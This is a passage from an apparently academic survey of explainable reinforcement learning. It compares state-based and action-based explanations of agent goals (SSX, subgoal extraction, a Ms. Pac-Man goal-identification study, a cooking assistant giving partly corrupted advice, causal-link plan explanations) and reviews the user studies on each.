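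The word "apparently" is needed because SSX outputs a picture of a state, which a person has to put into words. This is clearest in Pong, where Luss and colleagues also tried the method. In one strategic state, the agent's paddle is near the bottom of the screen while the ball travels toward the upper wall. They interpret this as waiting to see where the opponent moves before choosing an angle. That may be right, but the out-path count doesn't represent waiting or angles. Unlike in a goal tree, where a designer words the goal before the agent acts, an observer using SSX words it afterwards.

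### Telling Eat from Hunt

Luss and colleagues ran an online survey to find out whether strategic states help people. Each question showed either an SSX explanation or a VIPER explanation and asked which policy it explained, with Hunt, Eat and Unclear as the possible answers. Participants saw one worked example per method, then answered ten questions for each method, five about each policy. The researchers removed 5 of the 37 responses because they were probably accidental repeat submissions, leaving 32. The participants had quantitative or technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily experts in AI.

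Luss and colleagues built a display called Viper-D for VIPER, because a bare list of rules would have been hard to read. It showed five rules and three boards, which marked where each rule allowed Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill to be. The SSX display showed rows of complete game boards. Each row represented a meta-state, and the last board in the row, which had a pink background, was its strategic state.

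Participants identified the policy more accurately with SSX than with Viper-D (p = 0.01). Of the 320 answers for each method, fewer than 5% were "Unclear" with SSX and more than 25% with Viper-D. Participants also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

This is good evidence that these pictures help people identify a policy's goal better than these rules do. It is weaker evidence for Luss and colleagues' broader conclusion that their perspective leads to better understanding of the policy, because the survey tested only goal identification, which suits state-based explanations. If the survey had instead asked people to predict Pac-Man's next move on a new board, the rules might have helped them more.

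Participants also knew that there were only two policies, Eat and Hunt. Choosing between them is much easier than working out an unknown agent's aim. To test whether people can work out an aim, we would need to ask them what the agent is trying to do without giving them options.

The displays differed in ways that had little to do with the choice between goals and actions. The SSX boards marked which food remained and which Pac-Man had eaten. The instructions for Viper-D listed no colours for food, and none of its three boards was for food. Since the task was to distinguish an agent that seeks food from one that doesn't, this probably gave SSX a considerable advantage. An action-based display that showed complete boards, with an arrow marking Pac-Man's next move, would have been a better comparison.

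Even within the SSX display, we can't tell how much the strategic states contributed, because each row also contained other boards from the same meta-state. A participant who saw food disappearing from one board to the next could answer "Eat" without looking at the pink board. Showing some participants the same rows with a randomly chosen board in pink would have separated the effect of the strategic state from that of the other boards.

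If "Unclear" answers counted as wrong, Viper-D would have scored lower even if people were equally reliable with both methods when they gave a definite answer. An explanation that leaves people unsure is still worse for most purposes, but it does less harm than one that makes them confidently wrong. How often each display led people to the wrong policy would therefore be more informative than overall accuracy.

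### Doors that any policy would use

One objection to SSX is that it describes the maze rather than the agent, since the doors in Four Rooms may only be bottlenecks that any agent would use. According to *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024), a paper on exploration by teams of agents, researchers often find bottlenecks by analysing the graph that connects the states or by counting visits after enough exploration.

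Luss and colleagues reply that bottlenecks and strategic states come from different data and have different uses. Researchers find bottlenecks from random walks and use them to help agents learn. SSX computes its paths from a trained policy and uses them to explain that policy, without separate access to the layout of the environment. In Four Rooms, for example, SSX also ranks the doors, and gives a higher rank to the door that leads straight to the goal's room.

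This reply only partly succeeds, because the out-path count can fail to reflect most of what the policy does. In the earlier line a1, a2, door, b1, b2, the door scores 4 if the agent moves right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time. It also scores 4 for an agent that moves left 90% of the time, because the most likely path from a1 to b1 still goes through the door, there being no other path. The count would therefore make the door the strategic state even for an agent that mostly walks away from it.

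Luss and colleagues mention a variant that would help, which weights each path by its likelihood instead of counting every path as 1. Adding the likelihoods of the four paths through the door gives a score of about 2.9 for the first agent and about 0.01 for the second. Weighting matters less for a policy that never makes certain moves, since paths that need those moves have a likelihood of zero, but it matters a great deal for policies that keep some randomness, as trained networks often do.

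Minipacman provides better evidence against the objection than Door-Key does. In Door-Key, the two policies have different strategic states, but they also face different environments, one of which requires a key, so the difference could come entirely from the environment. In Minipacman, Eat and Hunt play on the same board with the same rules and differ only in their rewards. Bottlenecks that depended only on the board would be the same for both policies, so showing them couldn't help anyone tell the policies apart. The user study therefore suggests that the SSX display as a whole contains information about the policy, although some of that information may come from the other boards in each row.

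A better way to show what is specific to a policy may be to find the point where the agent could have chosen differently. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) does this for pairs of agents that can complete a task by several strategies. It looks for states where the action probabilities differ most between strategies. These "strategy-critical states" are branching points, usually the last state that the strategies share before the agents commit to one. In a hall with two doors, this would be the last cell from which a robot might still head for either door. The exit from a hall with one door would not qualify, since every strategy would do the same thing there.

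*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* uses a language model, rather than the map or the policy, to identify the "key states" of a task in advance, and then rewards agents for reaching them. These may be good intermediate goals to give an agent, but they can't explain an already trained policy, because the language model gets no information about that policy.

There seems to be little follow-up work on SSX. The most similar method is an earlier one that also extracts subgoals from a trained agent but scores states differently.

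### Subgoals from random detours

Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, define the importance of a state by how hard it is to avoid. Suppose an agent in state s, on its way to a goal, makes several random moves and then follows its policy again. The importance of s is the probability that the agent returns to s before reaching the goal. The method estimates this probability by simulation in the agent's learned model of the environment.

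Importance can be interpreted causally as approximately how much the agent's chance of reaching the goal would fall if we blocked its usual action in s. A state with many alternatives has low importance, because the agent can go another way. The method picks out a subgoal wherever importance drops from above the average to below it along the agent's best path.

Sakai and colleagues tried this in a grid where the agent had to get a key, open a door and reach a goal. Importance was high around getting the key, going through the door and reaching the goal, and the method extracted these three as subgoals. Extracting the goal is less impressive than it looks, because importance has no meaning there and they set it to zero, which guarantees a drop at the end of any path whose last steps are important.

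The method gives a different result from SSX on the line of five cells. Suppose the agent is heading for b2 and we let it make one move other than its usual one. From a2, the door or b1, that move is a step to the left, and the agent then comes straight back. All three cells have an importance of 1, so the method doesn't distinguish the door from the other two, and the only subgoal is the final step to b2. SSX picks the door only because we specified that the cluster ended there.

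The methods also differ in a hall with two doors. If the robot prefers the left door, but its policy sends it through the right door whenever it has wandered to that side, the left door's importance falls, even though the preference for that door is what an observer could learn about this robot. Importance is highest for places the robot can't avoid, so the objection about bottlenecks applies even more strongly to Sakai and colleagues' method than to SSX. They note a related weakness on a motorway, where a car that misses its exit can't easily return to it, so the exit gets a low importance even though the decision there matters. They suggest measuring the effect on expected reward instead.

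That measure can mislead as a guide to goals, because it picks out states where a mistake would do the most harm, and the agent may not be trying to reach those states. Luss and colleagues looked at the states in minipacman with the largest gap between the best and worst actions. For a policy that always chooses the best action, this gap is the same quantity that VIPER uses to weight its records. Under Eat, which in this experiment included a penalty for eating the pill, Pac-Man was right beside the pill in these states. Under Hunt, it was fairly close to the ghost, and in one example a wrong move could get it eaten.

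Sakai and colleagues tested whether their subgoals were useful by rewarding a new, untrained agent for reaching them. The agent learned the task in fewer episodes with one subgoal than with none, and in fewer still with two. Additional subgoals made no significant difference. This shows that the key and the door are good milestones for the task. It doesn't show whether the first agent was steering toward them, because a bottleneck would also be a good milestone.

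They also ran a study with 60 people, who knew the agent needed the key and then the door, but not where either was. Each participant saw three explanations of the agent's route, in different grids. One showed every state on the route with the action taken there, one showed only the subgoals, and one showed randomly chosen steps. Participants rated how well they could predict the route, how succinct the explanation was and how good it was overall.

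The subgoals scored higher than the random steps on all three questions, so the choice of states matters. They also scored higher than the full series for succinctness. But overall ratings correlated strongly with being able to predict the route (r = 0.74) and hardly at all with succinctness (r = 0.08). Succinctness improved the overall rating only among people who felt able to predict the route. Sakai and colleagues conclude that users who want to understand the whole process should get the full series, and that subgoals suit users who need only an outline.

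The Pac-Man survey had no condition like this full series. Sakai and colleagues relied on participants' own judgement of whether they could predict the route, which may not match how well they would have predicted it. Their results still fit the expectation that a list of moves helps people follow a route, while an intermediate goal helps them understand its purpose. In a second experiment, participants saw the agent's past actions and its next one, along with one or more of the remaining subgoals. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the reason for the next action above 4 on average, compared with 3.38 for predicting the route from subgoals in the first experiment.

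## Telling what a Ms. Pac-Man agent is after

Sakai and colleagues asked people how well they could predict an agent's route, but did not test whether they could. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) checked people's answers in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They showed 100 people explanations of agents playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which of four goals each agent had and how confident they were in their answer. Participants chose the wrong goal about two-thirds of the time, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

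### Four agents in one maze

Ms. Pac-Man works much like minipacman. The food is dots, and eating one of the four energy pills turns the ghosts blue and makes them edible for a while. Towers and colleagues trained four agents, each with a different reward:

- Eat dots: 1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 for each pill and 1 for each blue ghost.
- Survive: 0.5 for every step without losing a life.
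- Lose a life: −0.5 for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Few human players would try to lose a life. Towers and colleagues included this goal because people who debug agents need to recognise behaviour that seems irrational as well as behaviour they expect.

Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gives more detail on the study. The researchers picked 20 moments, five from each agent's play. They favoured moments that differed from one another and in which the best action was much better than the worst. For each moment, they generated explanations of what each of the four agents would do there. Participants saw the game screen next to the explanation. Every screen appeared with all four agents, so participants couldn't tell an agent's goal from the screen alone.

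Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind and 1,600 in total. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The participants lived in North America or the UK, and all but three had played Ms. Pac-Man at least once or twice.

### From a video to a single move

The most detailed explanation was a video of the agent in a similar past situation. The method keeps a record of the agent's observations and actions, and a function E turns each observation into a short list of numbers. To explain a new observation ô, the method finds the recorded observation oᵢ with the smallest distance

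‖E(oᵢ) − E(ô)‖

and plays back what the agent did next. In an earlier survey by Towers, each clip covered 50 steps and lasted five seconds. The video shows real behaviour, but from a different moment, so it explains the present only if the agent acts alike in similar situations and the ghosts don't do something very different.

Another explanation gave the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. An ordinary Q-function predicts only the total. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, changed the network to predict the parts of this total separately:

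Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[Rₙ₋₁] + (everything from step N on), with n = N.

Here E[Rᵢ] is the reward the agent expects i steps from now, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts each prediction of the reward at a given moment toward the prediction the network makes one step later for that same moment.

Towers illustrates the difference with a small grid in which moving up has a Q-value of 3.26 and moving down has one of 3.52. The totals are similar, but moving up brings nothing for four steps and then all 3.26. Moving down brings 0.95 over the first two steps, 1.76 over the next two and 0.81 later. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, participants saw the 40 expected rewards as a chart, with a summary written by a language model. This explanation is about the future without being state-based, because it shows when the agent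 expects a reward but not which state will bring it. (Belief maps, which a later section covers, record expected states instead.)

The other two explanations covered only the next action. One was a feature-based explanation, which used a method called SARFA to make a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. Towers reports that SARFA had already helped chess players, who solved 72% of puzzles with its maps and 57% without them. The last was an action-based explanation, a short sentence naming the agent's next action, such as "move right".

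### Which goals people recognised

The table gives the overall accuracy for each explanation, followed by the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100.

| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
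| Heat map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Participants clearly beat chance for every goal only with the video. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. Nine did so with expected rewards, eight with next-action sentences and five with heat maps. We would expect about five to do so by guessing.

People who watched the videos mostly confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They mistook the agent that ate dots for the one that ate pills and ghosts 46 times, more often than they identified it correctly. An agent crossing the maze to reach a pill eats dots on the way, and an agent clearing dots may run into a pill, so a few seconds of play can fit either goal. Participants also chose "eat pills and ghosts" too readily. They gave this answer 153 times and were right 45% of the time, compared with about 60% when they answered "survive" or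 "lose a life".

The agent whose goal was to lose a life was hard to recognise for another reason: an agent can also get eaten by mistake. Participants thought it was after pills and ghosts 28 times and trying to survive 21 times. One participant commented that it was hard to know whether an agent meant to get eaten. Arghal and colleagues raised the same problem, and it may have been worse here because, as Towers and colleagues acknowledge, their agents sometimes played badly.

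Seeing expected rewards mainly helped participants identify the goal of losing a life. That goal accounts for about two thirds of the correct answers beyond what guessing would give. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who understood the chart could have identified it from the minus signs, but participants still missed it about half the time.

They were more likely to think the surviving agent was eating dots (42 answers) than trying to survive (27). The rewards for these two goals are easy to confuse. The surviving agent gets 0.5 at every step, while the agent that eats dots gets 1 every two or three steps, which averages between 0.33 and 0.5 per step. Close to the present, the chart for eating dots should have separate peaks. Further ahead, the agent is less sure when it will reach each dot, so the peaks should flatten and look more like the steady reward for survival.

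Participants who read the next-action sentences gave 46 correct answers about the survival agent, but much of this apparent success reflects a preference for that answer, as participants also chose "survive" for about a third of the questions on the other three agents. The sentences often couldn't identify an agent's goal on their own, because agents with different goals had the same best action in nine of the 20 moments. In five of those nine, the agents were the ones trained to eat dots and to survive.

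Correct answers to the next-action questions took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues suggest that people needed time to imagine how the move would serve each goal. But they ran this test for all four explanations, and 0.029 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of four p-values.

With the heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues take this to mean that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. This reading is plausible for the agent trying to lose a life, which participants thought was trying to eat dots 37 times and identified correctly only 16 times. For the agent that did eat dots, the most common wrong answer beat the correct one by only 30 to 27, which could easily be chance. The overall accuracy of 22.5% is also consistent with guessing, so we can say that the maps didn't help, but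 not that they misled people in general.

### Confidence and understanding

Participants said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. They got 38% of those 859 right, barely better than the 35% they got right overall.

Confident answers were more accurate than unconfident ones with the video, but not with next-action sentences. With the video, accuracy rose from 38% for unconfident answers to 49% for neutral ones and 57% for confident ones. With next-action sentences, it fell from 33% to 29% to 28%, though the fall is small and the 33% comes from only 51 answers. The 48 answers that participants were "very confident" about were right 21% of the time, less often than guesses would be. One participant found the next-action sentences easier than the other explanations "as I knew the intentions", although a sentence like "move right" doesn't give an intention.

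After each set of questions, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The video averaged 3.56 and the next-action sentence 3.50, although people were right nearly twice as often with the video. Expected rewards had the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy.

The same mismatch appears among the people who saw expected rewards. The 32 participants who said they had understood little or nothing got 42% of their answers right, compared with 32% for the 40 who said they had mostly or completely understood. These groups are too small to show that people who feel they understand less do better, but someone who had only the ratings would have been wrong about who could use the explanation.

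This is a reason for caution about the ratings that Kopecka and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues collected. The video came first here on both ratings and accuracy, so ratings aren't always misleading. But a researcher can only tell when they are misleading by also asking questions that have known answers.

Researchers still use ratings to measure how well people can predict an agent. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, reports an average rating of 4.00 for how able participants felt to anticipate the agents' next moves. That rating alone doesn't show whether they could actually anticipate them. Explanations can also improve people's predictions without significantly improving their ratings. Towers describes a study by Madumal and colleagues in which 120 people predicted the next action of an agent playing StarCraft II. They predicted best with causal explanations, but did not rate these explanations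 as significantly more predictable or reliable than the alternatives.

### Why the video did better

The two explanations that covered a longer stretch of the future came first and second, and the two that covered only the next action did about as well as guessing. This fits the idea that people need to see where behaviour leads before they can say what it is for. The results don't show that state-based explanations are better than action-based ones, because the video shows both each move and the situation it leads to, and we can't separate their effects using this survey.

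The explanations also differed in medium. One was a video, one a chart with text, one a still image and one a sentence. The video may have done best partly because people find films of a game easier to follow than charts. It also contained far more information than the name of one action. A list of the moves in the video would have been a fairer action-based comparison, and its final frame a fairer state-based one, but Towers and colleagues tested neither.

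*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021) compared two kinds of written explanation for an agent that plays text games. One explained each step, and the other summarised the whole trajectory based on its most important states. Participants rated the two about equally for readability, but the summary scored significantly higher for putting behaviour in the context of the agent's goals, and most participants said it made those goals easier to understand. This suggests that the advantage of a longer view doesn't depend on video. However, these results are also ratings, and the study did not ask participants to identify an unknown goal.

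None of the four explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man survey named an intermediate goal. A viewer might see the agent heading for the pill in the lower left corner, but would have to work out that the pill was the target. Towers had earlier developed a method that comes closer to doing so. It divides an agent's past behaviour into "skills", repeated sequences of actions that seem to serve a common purpose, and shows a video of the current skill with a description written by a person. In a survey of 26 students, this "plan explanation" averaged 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the same kind of video without the description and 3.5 for a video of a similar situation.

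The descriptions therefore seem to have made the explanation more popular. But Towers left them out of the goal identification survey, so we don't know whether they help people recognise what an agent is after. He also notes that people impose this kind of goal on the agent, which may not have learned it as an objective.

### Predicting an action, a goal or a subgoal

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, discuss which questions researchers should ask in studies like this one. In their example, a soldier in a small grid world protects a farmer from skeletons. The soldier's next action is to move north, its subgoal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its end goal is to keep the farmer safe. A researcher could ask people to predict any of the three.

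Next-action prediction favours explanations that give precise information about the present choice. It is easy to run, because the researcher only needs to look up what the policy does. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who can predict each of them may still not see what the goal is. Goal identification favours explanations that convey a longer-term purpose. It requires the researcher to train a separate agent for every goal on the list, and the results depend on which goals are listed. If Towers and colleagues had replaced "eat pills and ghosts" with a goal that looks nothing like eating dots, people would probably have recognised the dot-eating agent more often.

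Each test also excludes explanations that contain its answer. The next-action sentences, which came third in the Ms. Pac-Man survey, would make next-action prediction trivial, as a sentence naming the end goal would for goal identification.

In subgoal prediction, people predict what the agent is trying to do over its next few actions. This task is useful for comparing action-based and state-based explanations because neither the next action nor the end goal reveals the subgoal. An explanation that names the subgoal would reveal the answer, but researchers could still test it by asking people to predict the subgoal that follows.

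Researchers can check a participant's answer about the end goal against the reward they used in training, and an answer about the next action against the policy, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal. They suggest that researchers may have to pick states by hand and label each with a reasonable subgoal that is consistent with what the agent does next. A participant's score would then measure agreement with the researchers, who could be wrong about the agent.

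One way around this is to ask about events instead of aims. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave participants explanations of which tasks a team of agents might do next, then asked them questions about the agents' behaviour. Participants answered significantly more questions correctly than with a baseline explanation. Researchers can check whether a task happened without judging what the agents intended. But an agent can complete a task by accident while pursuing something else, as when Ms. Pac-Man eats dots on the way to a pill.

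Researchers could run a Ms. Pac-Man agent many times from the same moment and record what it usually reaches next, such as a particular energy pill. They would then remove that pill and run the agent again. If it took a different route, the pill would count as its subgoal at that moment. If it went to the same corner anyway, the researchers would drop that question from the study. Participants would see the original screen with an explanation and choose the agent's subgoal from the pill, a ghost, a patch of dots and an escape route. The correct answer would then depend on how the agent responds to the pill, not on how an observer describes its behaviour.

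## A kitchen assistant that names the meal each step is for

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man survey didn't have to act on the explanations, but someone who takes advice from a program has to decide whether the advice is good before acting on it. Das, Kim and Chernova (2023), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, studied this with an assistant for a cooking game. The assistant recommends one action at a time, and one version also names the meal the action is for. That version combines the two kinds of explanation by telling the player both what to do now and which intermediate goal it serves.

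The assistant gets its recommendations from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from the current state to a goal. A planner needs a model of the task, in which every action has preconditions (facts that must be true before anyone can perform it) and effects (facts it changes). For example, chopping a tomato might require a whole tomato and a free board, and result in a chopped tomato. Das and colleagues were interested in assistants that sometimes give wrong advice or stop working, so they tested both situations.

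### Three ways to recommend chopping a tomato

Players saw the assistant's advice in one of three wordings:

- the action alone, such as "Chop the tomato"
- a causal-link explanation, which adds every meal that the action could serve
- a subgoal-based explanation, such as "Chop the tomato for the salad meal"

The meals are subgoals that Das and colleagues defined in advance, as the designer of a goal tree does. The assistant matches each recommended action to the meal it contributes to and adds that meal's name to the advice. If four of the six meals on a menu contain chopped tomato, the causal-link wording rules out two meals and the subgoal wording rules out five.

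Comparing subgoals with causal links is a harder test than comparing them with bare actions. The causal-link wording lists more meals than the subgoal wording, including the right one, so any advantage of the subgoal wording can't be due to length, though length might have explained the advantage of the combined explanations that Kopecka and colleagues tested.

### How causal links explain a step

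Researchers had used causal links to explain plans for years before the kitchen study. A causal link joins two actions, A and B, when A makes a fact e true, B needs e, and no action between them makes e false. A program can therefore answer "Why A?" with "A achieves e, which makes B possible", then explain B in the same way, and so on until it reaches the goal.

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned such chains into logical proofs. One of their examples is a plan for sending a picture from a phone. To explain why the user must open the photo album, the program reasons as follows:

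1. Opening the album puts the phone in album mode, which the user needs for selecting a picture.
2. Selecting a picture makes it possible to press "send by e-mail".
3. Pressing "send by e-mail" is part of a larger task, sending the picture.
4. Sending the picture is part of the problem the user set, so it needs no further reason.

Each line of the explanation follows from the plan by a fixed rule, so the explanation is correct if the planner is. This guarantee helps little when the planner is wrong about the kitchen. The explanation also doesn't show that a step is unavoidable, because a step counts as necessary if removing it would break this plan, even if another plan could do without it.

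A step often has far too many correct explanations to choose from. For a plan with 47 steps, counting both basic actions and larger tasks, Seegebarth and colleagues gave their program two seconds per step to find as many explanations as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, averaging 961. Steps near the beginning tend to have the most, because the number of chains can grow exponentially with the distance to the goal.

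The program could give explanations that are correct but odd, such as that the user is sending the picture in order to have it attached to an e-mail. To address this, Seegebarth and colleagues added a more abstract goal, getting the picture to the other person, which the program can recognise when the more concrete conditions are met. Similarly, the kitchen assistant names the meal, a goal someone would care about, instead of listing the chain from chopped tomato to filled bowl to finished salad.

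Causal links can even produce a false purpose. In an example from *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (Lindner and Olz, 2022), a robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and make sure there is always one in there. The fridge has room for only one, so it must be empty before the robot can refill it, and serving the coke empties it. This creates a causal link from serving to refilling, which the usual method turns into the explanation that the robot serves the coke so that it can refill the fridge.

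Lindner and Olz separate effects that make a later action possible from effects that make it necessary, which they call demanders. To find a demander, they suppose the effect had not occurred and check whether the goal could then be reached without the later action, and perhaps without others. If the fridge had still held a coke, the robot could have skipped the refill, so the empty fridge is a demander. The robot can then say that serving the coke requires it to refill the fridge.

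A list of meals written in advance avoids most explanations that name a side effect as the purpose. Chopping a tomato dirties the board, but "a dirty board" isn't on the list, so the assistant can't give it as the reason for chopping. The list doesn't help when one action serves two meals. If one chopped tomato goes into both a salad and a soup, "for the salad meal" is true but incomplete. Lindner and Olz describe a related problem, in which a robot brings coffee and water to someone who wanted a drink, and the causal links can't determine which of the two was meant as the drink.

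### What players did with the advice

Das and colleagues recruited 120 people and kept data from 105, in seven groups of 15. Six groups had an assistant that used one of the three wordings and gave either sound or partly corrupted advice. The seventh group played without recommendations. In the corrupted conditions, about 15% of the recommendations were wrong.

The study measures both how often players follow good advice and how often they avoid bad advice, because a player could do the first perfectly by always obeying the assistant and the second by always ignoring it. Players who were told the meal did better on both measures, but the difference in avoiding bad advice was significant in only one of two games. While they had the assistant's help, they also had a lower plan cost, which is the total cost of a player's actions.

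Das and colleagues then removed the assistant and let people keep playing alone. Players who had previously seen subgoals again did better, but the difference was significant only against the group that had received partly corrupted advice as bare actions.

This result has at least two possible explanations. Hearing the meals may have taught people how the steps fit together, and they could still use that knowledge when the advice stopped. Or the people who saw bare actions may have learned bad habits from the corrupted advice, because nothing in "Chop the tomato" helped them recognise which steps were wrong. Either would be a reason to add subgoals to an unreliable assistant. But if subgoals were generally better for learning the task, we would also hope to see a clear advantage over causal links, and over bare actions when all the advice was sound.

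The groups may have been too small to show a benefit from subgoals. With 15 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about one standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the lack of significant results is not evidence that subgoals made no difference.

Das and colleagues also found that people preferred the subgoal explanations, but this result comes from a separate study with 20 participants. As the Ms. Pac-Man survey showed, people can like an explanation without being able to use it.

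### Errors that the meal's name gives away

To create a bad recommendation, Das and colleagues replaced the correct step with a step for a later meal. This matters a great deal for the results, because an explanation that names the meal also reveals the mistake. A cook who is making a salad and reads "Boil the water for the pasta meal" can tell that the advice is wrong without knowing anything about boiling water. If the advice is only "Boil the water", the cook has to remember that the salad doesn't need any.

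The subgoal wording thus gave players the fact that distinguished good advice from bad. This helps when an assistant makes this kind of mistake, for instance because it has lost track of which meal comes next. Other mistakes would show up differently in the explanation, or not at all. The table shows four made-up recommendations to a cook who is making a salad, and only the first is like the errors in the study.

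| Mistake | Recommendation | Likely effect of naming the meal |
|---|---|---|
| The step belongs to a later meal | "Boil the water for the pasta meal" | The cook notices that the meal is wrong |
| The step isn't part of the recipe | "Peel the potato for the salad meal" | The cook may assume that this salad contains potato |
| The step is already done | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal" | None, because the meal is right and only the chopping board shows the mistake |
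| The step is right but the label is wrong | "Chop the tomato for the pasta meal" | The cook may reject good advice |

The potato is the most worrying case. Someone might question an unexplained instruction to peel a potato in the middle of making a salad, but a stated reason makes the step look like part of a plan. A wrong subgoal can therefore make a bad action seem justified. We can't tell from the kitchen study how often this happens, because its corrupted recommendations came with labels that fitted the corrupted step. In effect, the assistant chose actions badly but still explained them correctly.

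In practice the two parts often share the same faults. If a planner has the wrong recipe for the salad, it will recommend the potato and also match it to the salad. Seegebarth and colleagues' program could even prove that the step was necessary for the plan.

A follow-up could keep the three wordings and vary the mistakes. Some players would get steps from later meals, others useless steps that the assistant assigns to the current meal, and others sound advice with the wrong meal attached. If subgoals helped only with steps from later meals, that would show they work as a warning about order. If they also helped with useless steps, players must be comparing the step with the meal and noticing that it doesn't contribute.

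### Reasons for and against giving both

The action and the subgoal are useful at different moments. A player who hears only "make the salad" may not know where to start, and one who hears only "chop the tomato" doesn't know what to do next if the assistant stops giving instructions. The subgoal also helps when the recommended step is impossible. If there are no tomatoes left, a player who knows the tomato was for a salad can use a pepper instead.

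Giving both the instruction and its purpose can also help a person notice when the two don't fit together. This only works for people who know which meal is due or roughly what goes into it. For someone who has never seen the dish, adding "for the salad meal" doesn't make the instruction any easier to judge.

An earlier trial found no benefit from adding a purpose to instructions. In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014) asked 59 people to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television with the help of an electronic assistant. Everyone got instructions about which cable went where, and 30 people also saw two explanations of what a step was for, such as carrying the picture from the Blu-ray player to the television.

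Bercher and colleagues expected the explanations to make people more confident that they had connected everything correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence averaged 4.50 with explanations and 4.66 without. People also rated the assistant lower overall with explanations, at 25.8 out of 30 compared with 27.4 without. Neither difference was significant, so the explanations may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

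The trial differs from the kitchen study in ways that could account for this. Its instructions were always right, so explanations had no mistakes to reveal. Confidence was close to the top of the scale in both groups, which left little room for it to rise. Confidence is also a poor measure of whether people understood what they were doing. Some participants were certain that the setup worked although they had forgotten to connect some of the cables, and an explanation that made them less certain would have been a good one.

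Bercher and colleagues suspect the timing was part of the problem. The explanations appeared unasked, after the instruction they referred to. Some participants suggested putting the explanation first, and a few who had clicked past the explanations praised them for being optional. Bercher and colleagues think assistants should be able to explain themselves but be careful about doing so unasked.

"For the salad meal" is four words long, whereas the longer of the two explanations ran to about 50 words and traced the signal through an adapter, two cables and the amplifier. Seegebarth and colleagues note that a longer explanation generally contains more information but can overburden the user, and that an experienced user needs less detail. Someone who has taken many pictures with a phone only needs to hear "get a picture", without the steps for opening the camera. Winikoff and Sidorenko concluded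 that explanations can also be too short.

A subgoal of a few words is probably quick enough to read that the assistant can show it every time, at least when the advice is unreliable and the person knows the task. The full chain of reasons is better kept for when someone asks. This doesn't solve the problem of the potato, and a longer explanation could make it worse by giving more plausible reasons for the same mistake.

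### Total moves to a strategic state

Another way to combine the two is the proposal by Luss and colleagues to tell the user the total moves to one of SSX's strategic states. The program would get these totals by subtracting the agent's present state from the strategic state. For a robot in column 2 and row 1 that is heading for a door in column 5 and row 3, the difference is

(5 − 2, 3 − 1) = (3, 2),

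so the explanation would be "three steps right and two steps up, to the door". Luss and colleagues hope that this would have the benefits of both kinds of explanation, but they haven't tested it.

On an open floor, the number of moves remaining would give the user a simple way to check on the robot. The total starts at five. If the robot moves right, two steps right and two steps up remain, so the total falls to four. Every move along a shortest route reduces the total by one, so a user who sees it go up has reason to think that the robot has changed its plan or made a mistake.

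This check breaks down when something is in the way. Suppose the robot is standing against the bottom wall, with one crate directly to its right and another directly above it. The door is still three columns to the right and two rows up. The robot's shortest route is now one step left, two up and four right. The steps left and right partly cancel, so the net moves are the same as before:

(4 − 1, 2) = (3, 2).

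A user who hears "three steps right and two steps up" would expect the robot to move right or up, but it can do neither. After the first step left, the remaining total rises from five to six, as if the robot had gone the wrong way. The user would also expect five moves, when the real route takes seven.

One remedy is to count moves in opposite directions separately instead of cancelling them out. "One left, two up and four right, to the door" gives the correct length and shows the user that there is a detour, though not the order of the moves. To produce this version, the program needs the path the policy is likely to take, not just the two states. SSX already computes the most likely paths between states, so it could supply the numbers.

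Other parts of the state are harder to translate into moves. In Door-Key, the difference between having no key and having one translates easily into "get the key". In minipacman, the strategic state also specifies where the ghost is, but Pac-Man can't move the ghost. If Pac-Man steps back from the pill, waits for the ghost to leave and returns to the same square, its net moves are zero, and "zero moves" wouldn't explain why it stepped back. A usable explanation would have to distinguish the changes the agent is going to make from those it is waiting for.

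### Choosing the level of detail

A system can also offer actions and goals as separate accounts of the same events, and let each user choose between them. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, describe a framework of this kind with three levels:

- The implementation level is for developers and uses the concepts of the programming language.
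- The design level is for people who design agents, and describes behaviour in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions.
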